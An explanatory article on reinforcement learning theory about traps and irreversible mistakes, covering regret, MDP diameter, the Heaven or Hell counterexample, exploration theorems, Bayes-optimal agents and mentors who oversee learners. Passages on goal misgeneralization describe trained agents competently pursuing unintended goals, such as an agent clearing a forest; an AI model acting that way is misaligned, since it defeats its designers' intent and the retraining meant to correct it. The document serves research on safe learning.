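# Irreversible actions and traps: when a learning system can recover from its mistakes

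## What makes a mistake impossible to recover from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical score, called the reward. The method depends on making mistakes. A program learning a video game loses many times, but each loss does almost no harm because the game starts again. Outside games, a system often cannot start over. An *irreversible action* is one after which no sequence of later actions restores the earlier state. A *trap* is a state that permanently lowers the reward a learner can obtain in the long run, however well it behaves from then on.

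Research on traps comes from both learning theory and AI safety. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on learning in very general environments, contrasts Atari games, where a player who loses just starts again, with a robot that drives off a cliff and can't use what it learned. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that a learner can make up for any error. They give the counterexample of a self-driving car crash, which good driving afterward does not offset. Collecting a deployed AI system's errors and retraining it, a common way to fix its faults, rests on a similar assumption.

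### A machine that can jam or break

Suppose a machine in a workshop is run by a controller, the *agent* that makes the decisions. At every step the machine is in one of three *states*: running, jammed or broken. While the machine is running, the agent can take one of three *actions*: feed material at the normal rate, force the feed, or switch off the overload protection. The agent earns a *reward* of 1 for each step in which the machine runs and 0 for every other step. Forcing the feed jams the machine for 10 steps, after which it runs normally again. Switching off the protection breaks the machine permanently, so the agent never earns any reward again. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions. The best policy here is to always feed at the normal rate, but the agent does not know at the start what the three actions do.

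A model of this kind is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An agent in some state picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state according to fixed probabilities. For example, forcing the feed might jam the machine only one time in five. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. "Jammed" is therefore, strictly speaking, ten states, one for each number of idle steps left.

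*Regret* is the reward a learner loses compared with following a reference policy, by default the best one, from the start. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012), a paper on learning in MDPs, defines regret as the best attainable reward per step times the number of steps, minus the reward the learner earned. In the workshop, the best policy earns 1,000 over 1,000 steps. A jam reduces that by 10. A break after step *t* reduces it by the remaining 1,000 − *t*, which is 900 if the break comes after step 100.

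Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than time, so that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Suppose the agent forces the feed 20 times before it learns not to, and loses 200 in total. Its average loss is 0.2 per step over 1,000 steps and 0.002 over 100,000. If it instead breaks the machine after step 100, its average loss is 0.9 per step over 1,000 steps and 0.999 over 100,000. The average doesn't shrink because the broken machine adds to the loss at every later step. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) characterises a trap as a situation in which the agent's regret grows at least in proportion to time.

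Some work measures regret more leniently, against the best policy from the agent's current state rather than from the start. On that measure, a controller that has broken its machine makes no further errors, because no policy could earn a reward from a broken machine. Plaut and colleagues object to the practice for this reason. Kosoy argues that algorithms that achieve low regret on the lenient measure, across sufficiently general classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration and the measure doesn't penalise the consequences.

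### Which states lead back to which

Researchers classify MDPs by how freely an agent can move between their states. The first three classes below follow Bartlett and Tewari, and the last follows Plaut and colleagues.

| Class | Condition | The workshop machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, the agent keeps coming back to every state | Even normal feeding jams it now and then; nothing breaks it |
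| Communicating | For any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second | It can jam but not break |
| Weakly communicating | As above, plus states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does | It can jam but not break, and has a short running-in period when new |
| Multichain | None: the general class | It can jam and break |

In a weakly communicating MDP, the best attainable average reward is the same from every state. In a multichain MDP, it can differ from one closed-off part to another, as *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes. In the workshop, the best attainable average is 1 while the machine runs and 0 once it has broken. A multichain MDP can contain traps but doesn't have to. For example, an agent that must commit permanently to one of two equally good machines can't reverse its choice, but it loses nothing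 by choosing either one.

The *diameter* measures how hard it is to get back. It is the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. For a machine that can only jam, the diameter is 10. Bartlett and Tewari prove that the long-run loss from being in a worse state rather than a better one is at most the best reward per step times the expected number of steps to reach the better state. For a fresh jam, this bound is 1 × 10, which is exactly the loss.

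If the machine can break, the diameter is infinite and the usual guarantees no longer hold. *REGAL* cites an algorithm for communicating MDPs whose regret bound is proportional to the diameter and, apart from logarithmic factors, to the square root of the number of steps. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes an algorithm whose regret grows only logarithmically with time in every communicating MDP. No comparable guarantee is possible for MDPs in general, because the agent may enter a state from which it can't reach the rewarding ones.

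"Ergodic" is used in more than one sense, which causes some confusion. In the strict sense of the table, it is a very strong condition because it has to hold even for the worst policy. Many authors use it more loosely, and Leike's own list of common assumptions describes ergodicity as the agent's ability to recover from any mistake. In this looser usage, a *non-ergodic environment* is one where some states cannot be reached from others under any policy. Other terms vary too. Leike uses "weakly communicating" for what Bartlett and Tewari call "communicating".

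### Irreversible and ruinous are different things

Kosoy gives an exact test for whether an action avoids traps. The test uses the value of a state, which is the largest total reward the agent can obtain from there. In this total, a reward *n* steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. The total is then multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the agent plans. An action avoids traps if, in the limit as γ approaches 1, it preserves the value of the current state.

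In the workshop, a machine that has just jammed has value γ¹⁰, which is 0.904 for γ = 0.99, 0.990 for γ = 0.999, and 1 in the limit, so forcing the feed passes the test. It is a *recoverable* mistake, because its total loss stays small if the agent acts well afterwards. A broken machine has value 0 for every γ, so switching off the protection fails the test. An action that breaks the machine one time in a hundred also fails, because its limiting value is 0.99 and the limiting value of normal feeding is 1. The test is relative to the present state, so once the machine has broken, every action passes because the best value still attainable is zero.

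This test does not depend on whether the agent can go back. Cooking an egg is irreversible, but it leaves someone who wanted a cooked egg no worse off. Bartlett and Tewari give a formal example, a two-state MDP in which the agent can move from a state with a reward slightly below 1 to a state with a reward of 1 but can never return. The diameter is infinite, yet the move is an improvement. A system that refused every irreversible action would refuse this move and most of the actions that make any system useful.

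The opposite confusion, assuming that a mistake is recoverable in practice because the agent can eventually undo it, is more dangerous. Suppose the workshop can order a replacement for a broken machine, but delivery takes 100,000 steps. Formally, the trap is gone, because the agent can get from any state to any other. Switching off the protection now passes Kosoy's test, because even 100,000 idle steps become negligible in the limit of long horizons. But over the 1,000 steps that the workshop cares about, the loss is exactly the same as before. The regret bounds still hold, but they are useless here because they scale with the diameter, and with a diameter of 100,000 they exceed everything the machine could have earned.

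Leike's definition of a recoverable environment shows that whether a mistake is recoverable depends on how long the agent has to recover. It compares an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy with an agent that followed the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the difference in the value the two can still expect shrinks to zero as the switch comes later. With γ fixed at 0.99, even the machine that can only jam is not recoverable, because a jam just before the switch always removes nearly a tenth of the value ahead. If the agent's horizon lengthens over time, the same machine is recoverable.

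### What retraining can change

*Online correction* means continuing to train a deployed system on the situations and errors that arise in use. Its appeal is that nobody has to foresee those situations. This matters a good deal for *goal misgeneralization*, a fault in which a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent trained on a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level still goes there skilfully when the coin is elsewhere. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish this fault from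 a loss of ability. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It lost this ability and got stuck when its view was turned upside down, but it followed a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order as skilfully as before, piling up penalties. Their definition requires that the system could do the intended task and that its behaviour fits some other goal, but not that it represents that goal internally.

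Continued training looks like a natural remedy because the original data fit both goals equally well, and the first situations in which the goals require different actions supply the missing evidence. Shah and colleagues found that more varied training fixed the fault in the coin game, but also saw how hard it is to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment. A system that keeps learning after deployment does not need that foresight. Paul Christiano argues in *Low-Stakes Alignment* that such a system may behave badly for a time after conditions change, but that retraining on the new data will correct it, provided that nothing irreversible happens first.

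Other researchers try to prevent the fault before deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the best average result can leave a wrong goal in place, whereas training to minimise the worst expected regret rules this out. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

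An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows why Christiano's proviso matters. In Tree Gridworld, an agent that learns continuously and is never reset earns reward by felling trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first the agent was so unskilled that the same improvements helped it fell trees both sustainably and as fast as possible. As its skill grew, it cleared the forest in most copies of the environment. In the main version, trees still regrow very slowly when none are standing. After a long stretch of almost no reward, the agent learned to spare the last few trees, and both the forest and the reward recovered. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero. The agent again felled every tree, after which no policy could earn any reward.

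*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026), a robotics benchmark, isolates the same factor more carefully. A simulated robot arm learned to move objects on a table without outside resets. As the experimenters moved the target positions closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended permanently stuck rose from 0.10 to 0.95. They then added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch whatever fell. Objects left the table as often as before, but no run ended stuck. Learners also avoided getting stuck when the experimenters reset their surroundings between attempts. The benchmark counts a state as irreversible when a search finds no way back, which doesn't prove that no way back exists. Still, the paired design makes it hard to attribute the stuck runs to the difficulty of the task.

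The shelf and the reset both change the state of the world. Retraining changes only the policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, so the world stays in the state the mistake left it in. This hardly matters after a jam, because ten steps later the machine is running again and the corrected controller can apply what it has learned. After a break, the machine stays broken even though retraining has produced a controller that would never again switch off the overload protection.

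## Why can no algorithm learn its way past an unknown trap?

Retraining can't repair a broken machine, so a learner has to avoid breaking it. No algorithm can guarantee this if nothing the learner has seen distinguishes the action that breaks the machine from the harmless one, and the proof is short. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning hold only because their assumptions exclude this case.

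### Heaven or Hell

The standard counterexample is called Heaven or Hell. Only the agent's first action matters. One choice leads to heaven, where every later step earns a reward of 1, and the other leads to hell, where every later step earns 0. There are two possible environments, which differ only in which action leads to heaven, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Marcus Hutter used the example in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

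The actions are *a* and *b*. Action *a* leads to hell in environment 1 and to heaven in environment 2. The agent runs for *T* steps.

1. Before its first action, the agent has observed nothing that differs between the two environments. Whatever algorithm it runs, it therefore picks *a* with the same probability *p* in both.
2. In environment 1, the best policy picks *b* and earns *T*. The agent earns nothing with probability *p* and *T* otherwise, so its expected regret is *pT*.
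3. In environment 2, the best policy picks *a*. The agent goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected regret is (1 − *p*)*T*.
4. The two regrets add up to *T*, so the larger one is at least *T*/2.

The best the agent can do is toss a fair coin, which makes its expected regret exactly *T*/2 in both environments, or one half per step however long it runs. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees regret that grows more slowly than time. By that standard, even this class of two tiny environments is not learnable.

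The proof holds however much memory or computing power the agent has. The agent learns for certain which environment it is in from its first reward, but that is one step too late to avoid the trap. Kosoy gives a version closer to the workshop, in which one action earns 1 every time, the other ruins everything permanently, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The same four steps apply.

Even an agent with a safe option can't avoid large worst-case losses by waiting. Suppose the workshop machine earns 1/2 per step under normal feeding and has an untried switch that permanently raises the reward to 1 in one environment and permanently breaks the machine in another. An agent that throws the switch after *t* of *T* steps loses *t*/2 in the good environment and (*T* − *t*)/2 in the bad one. These losses add up to *T*/2 for every *t*, including *t* = *T*, which means never touching the switch.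 The worst-case loss is therefore at least *T*/4, which grows in proportion to time. Plaut and colleagues describe the same dilemma in general terms. An unexplored action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it.

### What the diameter does in a regret bound

Theorists have nonetheless proved strong guarantees for environments in which the agent can always return to earlier states. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents an optimistic algorithm, UCRL2. It picks the MDP with the highest attainable average reward among those that fit its observations so far, and follows a near-optimal policy for it. The agent earns high reward if that MDP is accurate; otherwise it earns less than expected, and the new observations are evidence against that MDP. UCRL2 computes a new policy whenever the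 number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles.

With probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ that the user chooses, the regret of UCRL2 after *T* steps is at most

34 · *D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T* · log(*T*/δ)),

where *S* and *A* count the states and actions, and *D* is the diameter, which measures how hard it is to get back. The diameter comes in because a wrong picture can lead the agent into a bad part of the environment, from which it may need up to *D* steps to return.

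The workshop machine that can jam but not break has 11 states, two actions and a diameter of 10. For δ = 0.05, the bound only becomes informative after about 650 million steps, because before that it exceeds *T*, the most the agent could lose. After 65 billion steps, it guarantees an average loss of at most about 0.11 per step, and the figure keeps falling. The constant makes the bound weak for short runs, but the problem is learnable because the bound grows more slowly than *T*. The number of steps the theorem needs to guarantee an average loss below a given level grows roughly with the square of the diameter.

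If the machine can also break, *D* is infinite, because no policy gets it from broken back to running. The theorem's upper bound on regret is then infinite too, so the theorem does not limit how large the regret can be.

The dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues also show that for any algorithm and any sufficiently large *D*, there is an MDP with that diameter in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(*D* · *S* · *A* · *T*), provided *T* is at least *D* · *S* · *A*. When *T* equals *D* · *S* · *A*, this bound is 0.015 · *T*, a fixed share of the maximum possible reward. If the way back takes longer, *D* is larger, so an agent can lose reward at that rate for more steps.

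Optimism is also dangerous when there are traps. UCRL2 assigns the maximum reward to any state it has never visited, so it seeks out switches it hasn't tried. Trying every switch is a sensible way to find the best one when all mistakes are reversible, but in a workshop where the machine can break, it leads the algorithm to break the machine.

### States that no policy can reach

The diameter can also be infinite because the formal description of a problem includes states that can't occur. In a common taxi-driving exercise, the agent can never reach 100 of the 500 formal states. These states are harmless, but UCRL2 keeps trying to reach them in case they offer a high reward, so its regret grows linearly. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* presents TUCRL, an algorithm that corrects this. Once TUCRL has tried an action in some state often enough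 without reaching a new state, it assumes that the action can't lead to one, though it rechecks this assumption from time to time. Its regret bound grows with the square root of time, apart from logarithmic factors, and depends on the diameter of only the part of the environment in which the agent can move around freely. In the taxi exercise, TUCRL learned successfully, while UCRL2 did not.

The abstract claims efficient learning in any finite MDP without prior knowledge, but the result assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. Without some such condition, the claim would contradict Heaven or Hell. A machine that can break violates the assumption, because the controller can reach the broken state and can't return. TUCRL can therefore handle states that the agent can't reach, but not reachable traps like this one.

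Even without traps, an agent that doesn't know which states it can reach loses reward. The paper gives an example in which an action leads to a better state with some unknown probability ε, which may be zero. After 1,000 failed attempts, the agent can't tell whether ε is zero or one in 10,000. If it gives up and ε is positive, it forgoes half of the attainable reward from then on, but if it keeps trying and ε is zero, it keeps losing reward on the attempts. The paper proves that any algorithm whose regret eventually grows only logarithmically must first lose reward at a constant rate, for a period whose length grows exponentially with the parameters of the MDP. Each attempt in this example loses only a little reward, but where there may be a trap, any attempt could be the agent's last.

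### Resets and lenient measures

A workshop can also avoid the problem by installing a new machine every 100 steps. Atari games and many other standard test problems have such resets. If the controller breaks 20 machines before it learns not to, it loses at most 20 × 100 = 2,000. Over 1,000 machines, or 100,000 steps, the average loss is at most 0.02 per step, and it keeps falling as the controller runs longer. With resets, an agent in Heaven or Hell needs at most one bad round to find out which action is which.

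However, this way of learning requires actual resets after fatal mistakes, and those mistakes could destroy a spacecraft or kill a surgical patient. Kosoy considers it unacceptable for such applications unless a simulation models the physical world accurately enough for the agent to make its fatal mistakes there.

Some theorists keep the periods but drop the resets. They apply the lenient measure of regret to each period, starting from whatever state the agent is in. Suppose the controller breaks its only machine in the first period. Its regret for that period is at most 100. In every later period, even the best policy earns nothing, so the controller adds no more regret and its total never exceeds 100. By this measure, it does much better than the workshop that replaced its machines and lost 2,000, even though only that workshop is still producing.

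*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proposes the lenient measure, which counts the wrong choice in Heaven or Hell as one wrong decision instead of as the loss of all later rewards, because a learner doesn't deserve much blame for a single decision that it had too little information to get right. This is a reasonable way to judge the learner, but the machine's owner wants to know how much it will produce, and a count of wrong decisions doesn't measure that.

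Lenient measures can also favour the wrong behaviour. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that an agent can satisfy one such criterion by steering into a trap, where the best policy is simple and therefore easy to learn. In an example from Jaksch and colleagues, an agent that cares only about its immediate reward has zero regret, measured along its own path, as long as it always takes the largest reward available, even if it never moves to states with higher rewards.

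### When lenient success is enough

In environments that Leike calls recoverable, an agent that does well on a lenient measure also does well on the strict one. An agent in these environments can make up for nearly all of its earlier bad behaviour by switching to the best policy, provided it switches late enough.

Leike proves that in a recoverable environment, given certain conditions on discounting, an agent that eventually becomes optimal has regret that grows more slowly than time. "Eventually optimal" is a lenient notion here. It means that the expected gap between the agent's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero when both start from the agent's current situation. The proof splits the agent's disadvantage against a faultless agent into two parts:

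- the agent may be in a worse situation because of its past mistakes;
- it may still be acting worse than the best policy would from there.

Recoverability makes the first part vanish, and eventual optimality makes the second vanish. In Heaven or Hell, the second part is zero from the second step on, but the first never shrinks.

The conditions on discounting concern how far ahead the agent looks. Every future step must carry some weight, or the agent could behave arbitrarily badly in the steps with no weight. The weights must never increase, or the agent could put off actions that lose reward until steps with low weight. The agent's effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries nearly all the weight, must grow more slowly than its age. An agent whose horizon grew in proportion to its age might repeatedly spend a constant fraction of that horizon exploring.

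Recoverability, by contrast, favors a growing horizon, because an agent with a fixed horizon may not have time to make up for a mistake, even on a machine that can only jam. Leike uses a discount that makes the horizon grow roughly with the square root of the agent's age. Every communicating environment with finitely many states is then recoverable. Thompson sampling is one algorithm that becomes optimal in the required sense. It repeatedly picks one hypothesis about the environment at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. Leike's theorem therefore gives it sublinear regret in any recoverable environment.

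Without recoverability, regret can be linear even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Suppose the workshop machine earns 1/2 per step under normal feeding, and a new overdrive setting earns 1 per step for ten steps and then breaks the machine. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the overdrive at about 0.65 and normal feeding at 0.5, so it chooses the overdrive. Over 1,000 steps, it earns 10 instead of 500. The agent knew the machine would break, but its horizon was too short for the later losses to change its choice.

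### Three ways out and what they cost

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make guarantees possible into three groups: the agent can recover from every error, it has prior knowledge, or it can get outside help. Any one of these would make the Heaven or Hell problem solvable.

**Recoverability** means that a path leads from hell back to the first decision. If that path takes *D* steps, an agent that chooses wrongly loses about *D* instead of everything. Plaut and colleagues group communicating MDPs, resets and lenient regret measures under this assumption, but only the first two concern the world itself. A lenient regret measure doesn't create a path out of hell. In a real deployment, the assumption means that someone can restore the earlier situation, or something equally good, in a time that is short compared with the period that matters, and no choice of algorithm can make this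 true.

**Prior knowledge.** If the agent knows in advance that it is in environment 2, it picks *a* and loses nothing. Some of the work that Plaut and colleagues review gives the agent an exact list of catastrophic actions. Other work gives it one policy known to be safe and also resets it periodically. Partial knowledge may not be enough. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) proposes methods for finding the best policy when the agent knows only which states each action can lead to. With this knowledge, a robot could tell that it could not climb back up a steep slope. In Heaven or Hell, however, the agent would know that both actions are final but not which one leads to the reward.

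Knowledge that is only probable reduces the loss, but the loss still grows in proportion to time. If the agent is 99% sure that *a* is safe, and is right to be that sure, its average loss from picking *a* is *T*/100, which is far less than *T*/2. The designers of a deployed system would have to know every trap that matters, including those that nobody has fallen into yet, and put that knowledge into a form the system can use. Kosoy argues that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do, but that it is hard to transfer because much of it is complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive.

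**Help.** An agent that can ask a mentor needs only one question in Heaven or Hell, and its regret falls to zero. Nobody has to write everything down in advance, because the mentor only has to judge the situations that come up. Plaut and colleagues have in mind mentors such as a doctor who oversees an AI surgeon or a backup driver in a self-driving car. The agent has to notice that it should ask, and then wait for the answer before it acts. The mentor has to be available at that moment and has to know the answer, since a mentor with no more information than the agent can only guess. Kosoy's guarantee, for example, requires an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some minimum probability.

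## Should a learner explore when exploring might destroy it?

A learner with no way to undo its mistakes, no prior knowledge and no mentor can't keep its regret low where there may be traps. A weaker standard would require only that it eventually behave as well as possible from whatever situation it has reached. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent meeting even this standard in every environment must explore so much that, under a mild assumption about its actual environment, it ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

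### Eventually doing one's best

The theorem covers far more than MDPs. It applies to any environment for which a computer could calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The environment may change over time and never return to the same state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are discounted and scaled as before, so no policy's value can exceed 1.

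An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the best value attainable from its current situation shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and another does so with probability 1/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better action must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent may keep choosing the worse one forever, as long as the share of steps on which it does so shrinks to zero.

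Both standards are lenient, so an agent that breaks its only machine at the first step can still meet them.

Thompson sampling meets the weak standard. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent, Inq, that meets the strong standard if its horizon is bounded. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more. Simpler schemes fail in environments this general. For example, an agent that makes a random choice with probability 1/*t* at step *t* can miss features of the environment that appear only at exponentially growing intervals.

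### Why the agent has to try everything

The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's value never comes arbitrarily close to 1, as it would if near-maximal rewards lasted for ever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. A workshop machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step violates it, but the assumption holds if the machine gives that reward except at every tenth step, when it stops for maintenance.

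Suppose the workshop has a switch that the agent could throw at any time, and that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent throws it three times and then never again.

1. There is another computable environment that matches the true one exactly until the fourth throw and pays the maximum reward for ever after it.
2. The agent never makes the fourth throw, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
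3. In the second environment, one more throw would always have brought a value of 1. The agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven Assumption.
4. The gap to the best policy therefore never closes in the second environment, which contradicts the claim that the agent is asymptotically optimal in all of them.

The agent must therefore throw the switch infinitely often. Even after 300 throws without a reward, it must throw the switch again, because there is an environment in which the 301st throw brings one. An induction extends the argument to any finite sequence of actions that a program could prescribe, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The paper calls this the Try Everything Lemma.

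Now suppose an agent repeatedly takes a course of action that destroys it with probability at least ε each time. Its chance of surviving *N* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1%, this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

More generally, the theorem shows that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability keeps recurring. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent is destroyed", and call the agent *incapacitated* if that event becomes inaccessible. They reason that an advanced agent in the physical world normally has many ways to destroy itself, so one with none left must have lost most of its abilities. They deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. The theorem would hold whether it meant, for example, that all later rewards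 are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which may still have opportunities for destruction on a vanishing share of steps.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of the cases it covers. If a mechanical interlock makes it impossible to break the workshop machine, that event is inaccessible from the start, and the theorem holds without the agent being harmed. The result is alarming only when a dangerous event remains accessible.

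Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply to any actual program. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal, even if all the environments are deterministic. But when Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of Inq, Thompson sampling and a third such agent, BayesExp, in a 10 × 10 grid, all three explored until they fell into a trap. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which deducted 30 points per step for ever.

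### When is a risky experiment worth it?

A *Bayes-optimal agent* assigns a prior probability to each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It explores only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss, so it doesn't have to try everything.

Suppose a known action gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent can instead flip an untried switch, which can't be undone. The switch gives 2 per step forever with probability 1 − *q* and 0 forever with probability *q*. Its average reward is 2(1 − *q*) per step, so the agent flips it only if *q* is below 1/2. Discounting makes no difference, because it scales both options equally.

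The threshold would be very different if the agent could go back. Over 1,000 steps, it would lose one step's reward if the result was bad and gain an extra 1,000 if it was good, so it would try the switch unless *q* was above 0.999.

A safe source of information changes the choice again. Let the agent spend 10 of its 1,000 steps on a test that earns nothing but reveals with certainty what the switch does. For *q* = 0.6, the options have these expected rewards:

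- leaving the switch alone earns 1,000;
- throwing it untested earns 2,000 × 0.4 = 800;
- testing it first earns 990 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = 1,386.

Even a fallible test could be worth having. If it passes every good switch but also one fatal switch in ten, a pass lowers *q* from 0.6 to 0.13.

Below about 2%, however, the Bayes-optimal agent skips the perfect test and throws the switch, because it loses less reward on average by taking the risk than by idling for ten steps. It isn't especially averse to destruction either. If no test were available and the switch yielded 100 instead of 2, the agent would throw it at any *q* below 0.99. It counts destruction only as the loss of future reward, so an owner who minds it for other reasons has to include those reasons in the reward.

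A Bayes-optimal agent may also stop exploring where exploration is harmless. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the switch never happening, and most of the rest to early steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth trying the second action at the start, because a policy that tries it once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for always taking the first action. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never makes one. If the second action starts giving a reward at step 150, the agent receives only half the available reward from then on.

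### The prior decides

*AIXI* is the Bayes-optimal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of general intelligence. Its prior gives every computable environment some positive probability, typically more to those that a short program can describe. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and discussed the problem further in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). His proof relies on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* explains. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the fate of agents that never stop.

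It is only as reasonable as the prior, though. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take, so a mistaken belief about an untried action can last for ever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* turns this into a theorem by constructing what it calls a *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy, for instance "feed at half speed and never touch anything else", and suppose it earns 0.5 per step. The construction mixes two hypotheses:

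- with a weight of about 99%, the world behaves as an ordinary universal prior would predict while the agent follows the policy, but pays 0 for ever after the first deviation;
- with a weight of about 1%, the ordinary universal prior is right throughout.

Deviating is then worth at most 0.01, against 0.5 for following the policy, so the agent follows the policy. While it does so, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so experience never changes their weights. The agent would deviate only if it expected the policy to earn less than about 0.01 per step.

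This is the choice with the untried switch again, with *q* at 0.99 and no test available. The prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability, so it is a valid prior for AIXI. The same paper shows that for any computable policy, some such prior makes AIXI perform almost exactly like that policy in every environment. Being Bayes-optimal therefore rules out very little behaviour by itself.

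An agent guided by its prior may never discover a harmless improvement. One remedy is to make it explore more than its prior would lead it to, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling. But a Thompson sampling agent keeps testing dangerous actions, and Cohen and colleagues show that it, among others, ends up destroyed or incapacitated. It satisfies their Try Everything Lemma even without the No Heaven Assumption.

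### Planning around traps is hard

Even with a sensible prior, a Bayes-optimal agent can do much worse than one that knows its environment. In the switch example, an informed agent earns 2 − *q* per step on average. An uninformed one earns the larger of 1 and 2(1 − *q*), so for *q* = 0.4 it loses 0.4 per step for as long as it runs. Kosoy makes the more general point that a prior containing traps is in general *unlearnable*, meaning that no algorithm's average loss, weighted by the prior, tends to zero as the horizon lengthens.

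Some priors with traps are still learnable, because the agent can study the environment safely before it commits. With the ten-step test, the total loss for *q* = 0.4 is 16, however long the agent runs. But deciding whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

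Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is also NP-hard. An exact plan has to account for what every action might reveal and what the agent would do next in each case, and the number of these branches grows very quickly. When there are no traps, an agent can avoid most of this work by using Thompson sampling, which takes polynomial time for an explicit list of small MDPs and comes close to Bayes-optimal performance over long horizons. But an agent using this method will eventually fall into a trap if there are any. Finding the optimal policy remains NP-hard even if every environment on the list is deterministic, and close approximations are also hard to find.

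Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's choices, even by revising its guesses until they settle on the right ones. A program can do this for a version of AIXI that only needs to get close to the best expected reward, but its output never shows when the current guess is good enough.

Kosoy suggests an approximation that needs less computation and starts from a set of actions known to be safe. The agent explores only among these, uses what it learns to certify more actions as safe, and repeats. If each hypothesis comes with its own list of safe actions, the designers can efficiently check in advance whether this procedure will reach an optimal policy. In effect, the agent is optimistic about uncertainty it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about the rest. Someone still has to supply the initial safe actions, and the agent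 may miss the best policy if the safe set stops growing.

### Is the answer a better rule or a better guide?

Cohen and colleagues end their paper by comparing artificial agents to children. For years, parents keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. They suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting". In an online discussion among AI safety researchers, a reader asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality, since it calls it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is too high.

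One author replied that the two proposals are compatible, and that the simplest form of parenting would guide a Bayes-optimal agent. He agreed that such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one. But how much it explores depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior, so Bayes-optimality doesn't ensure the right balance. It makes sense to use a parent if it can steer the agent towards situations where learning and safety conflict less.

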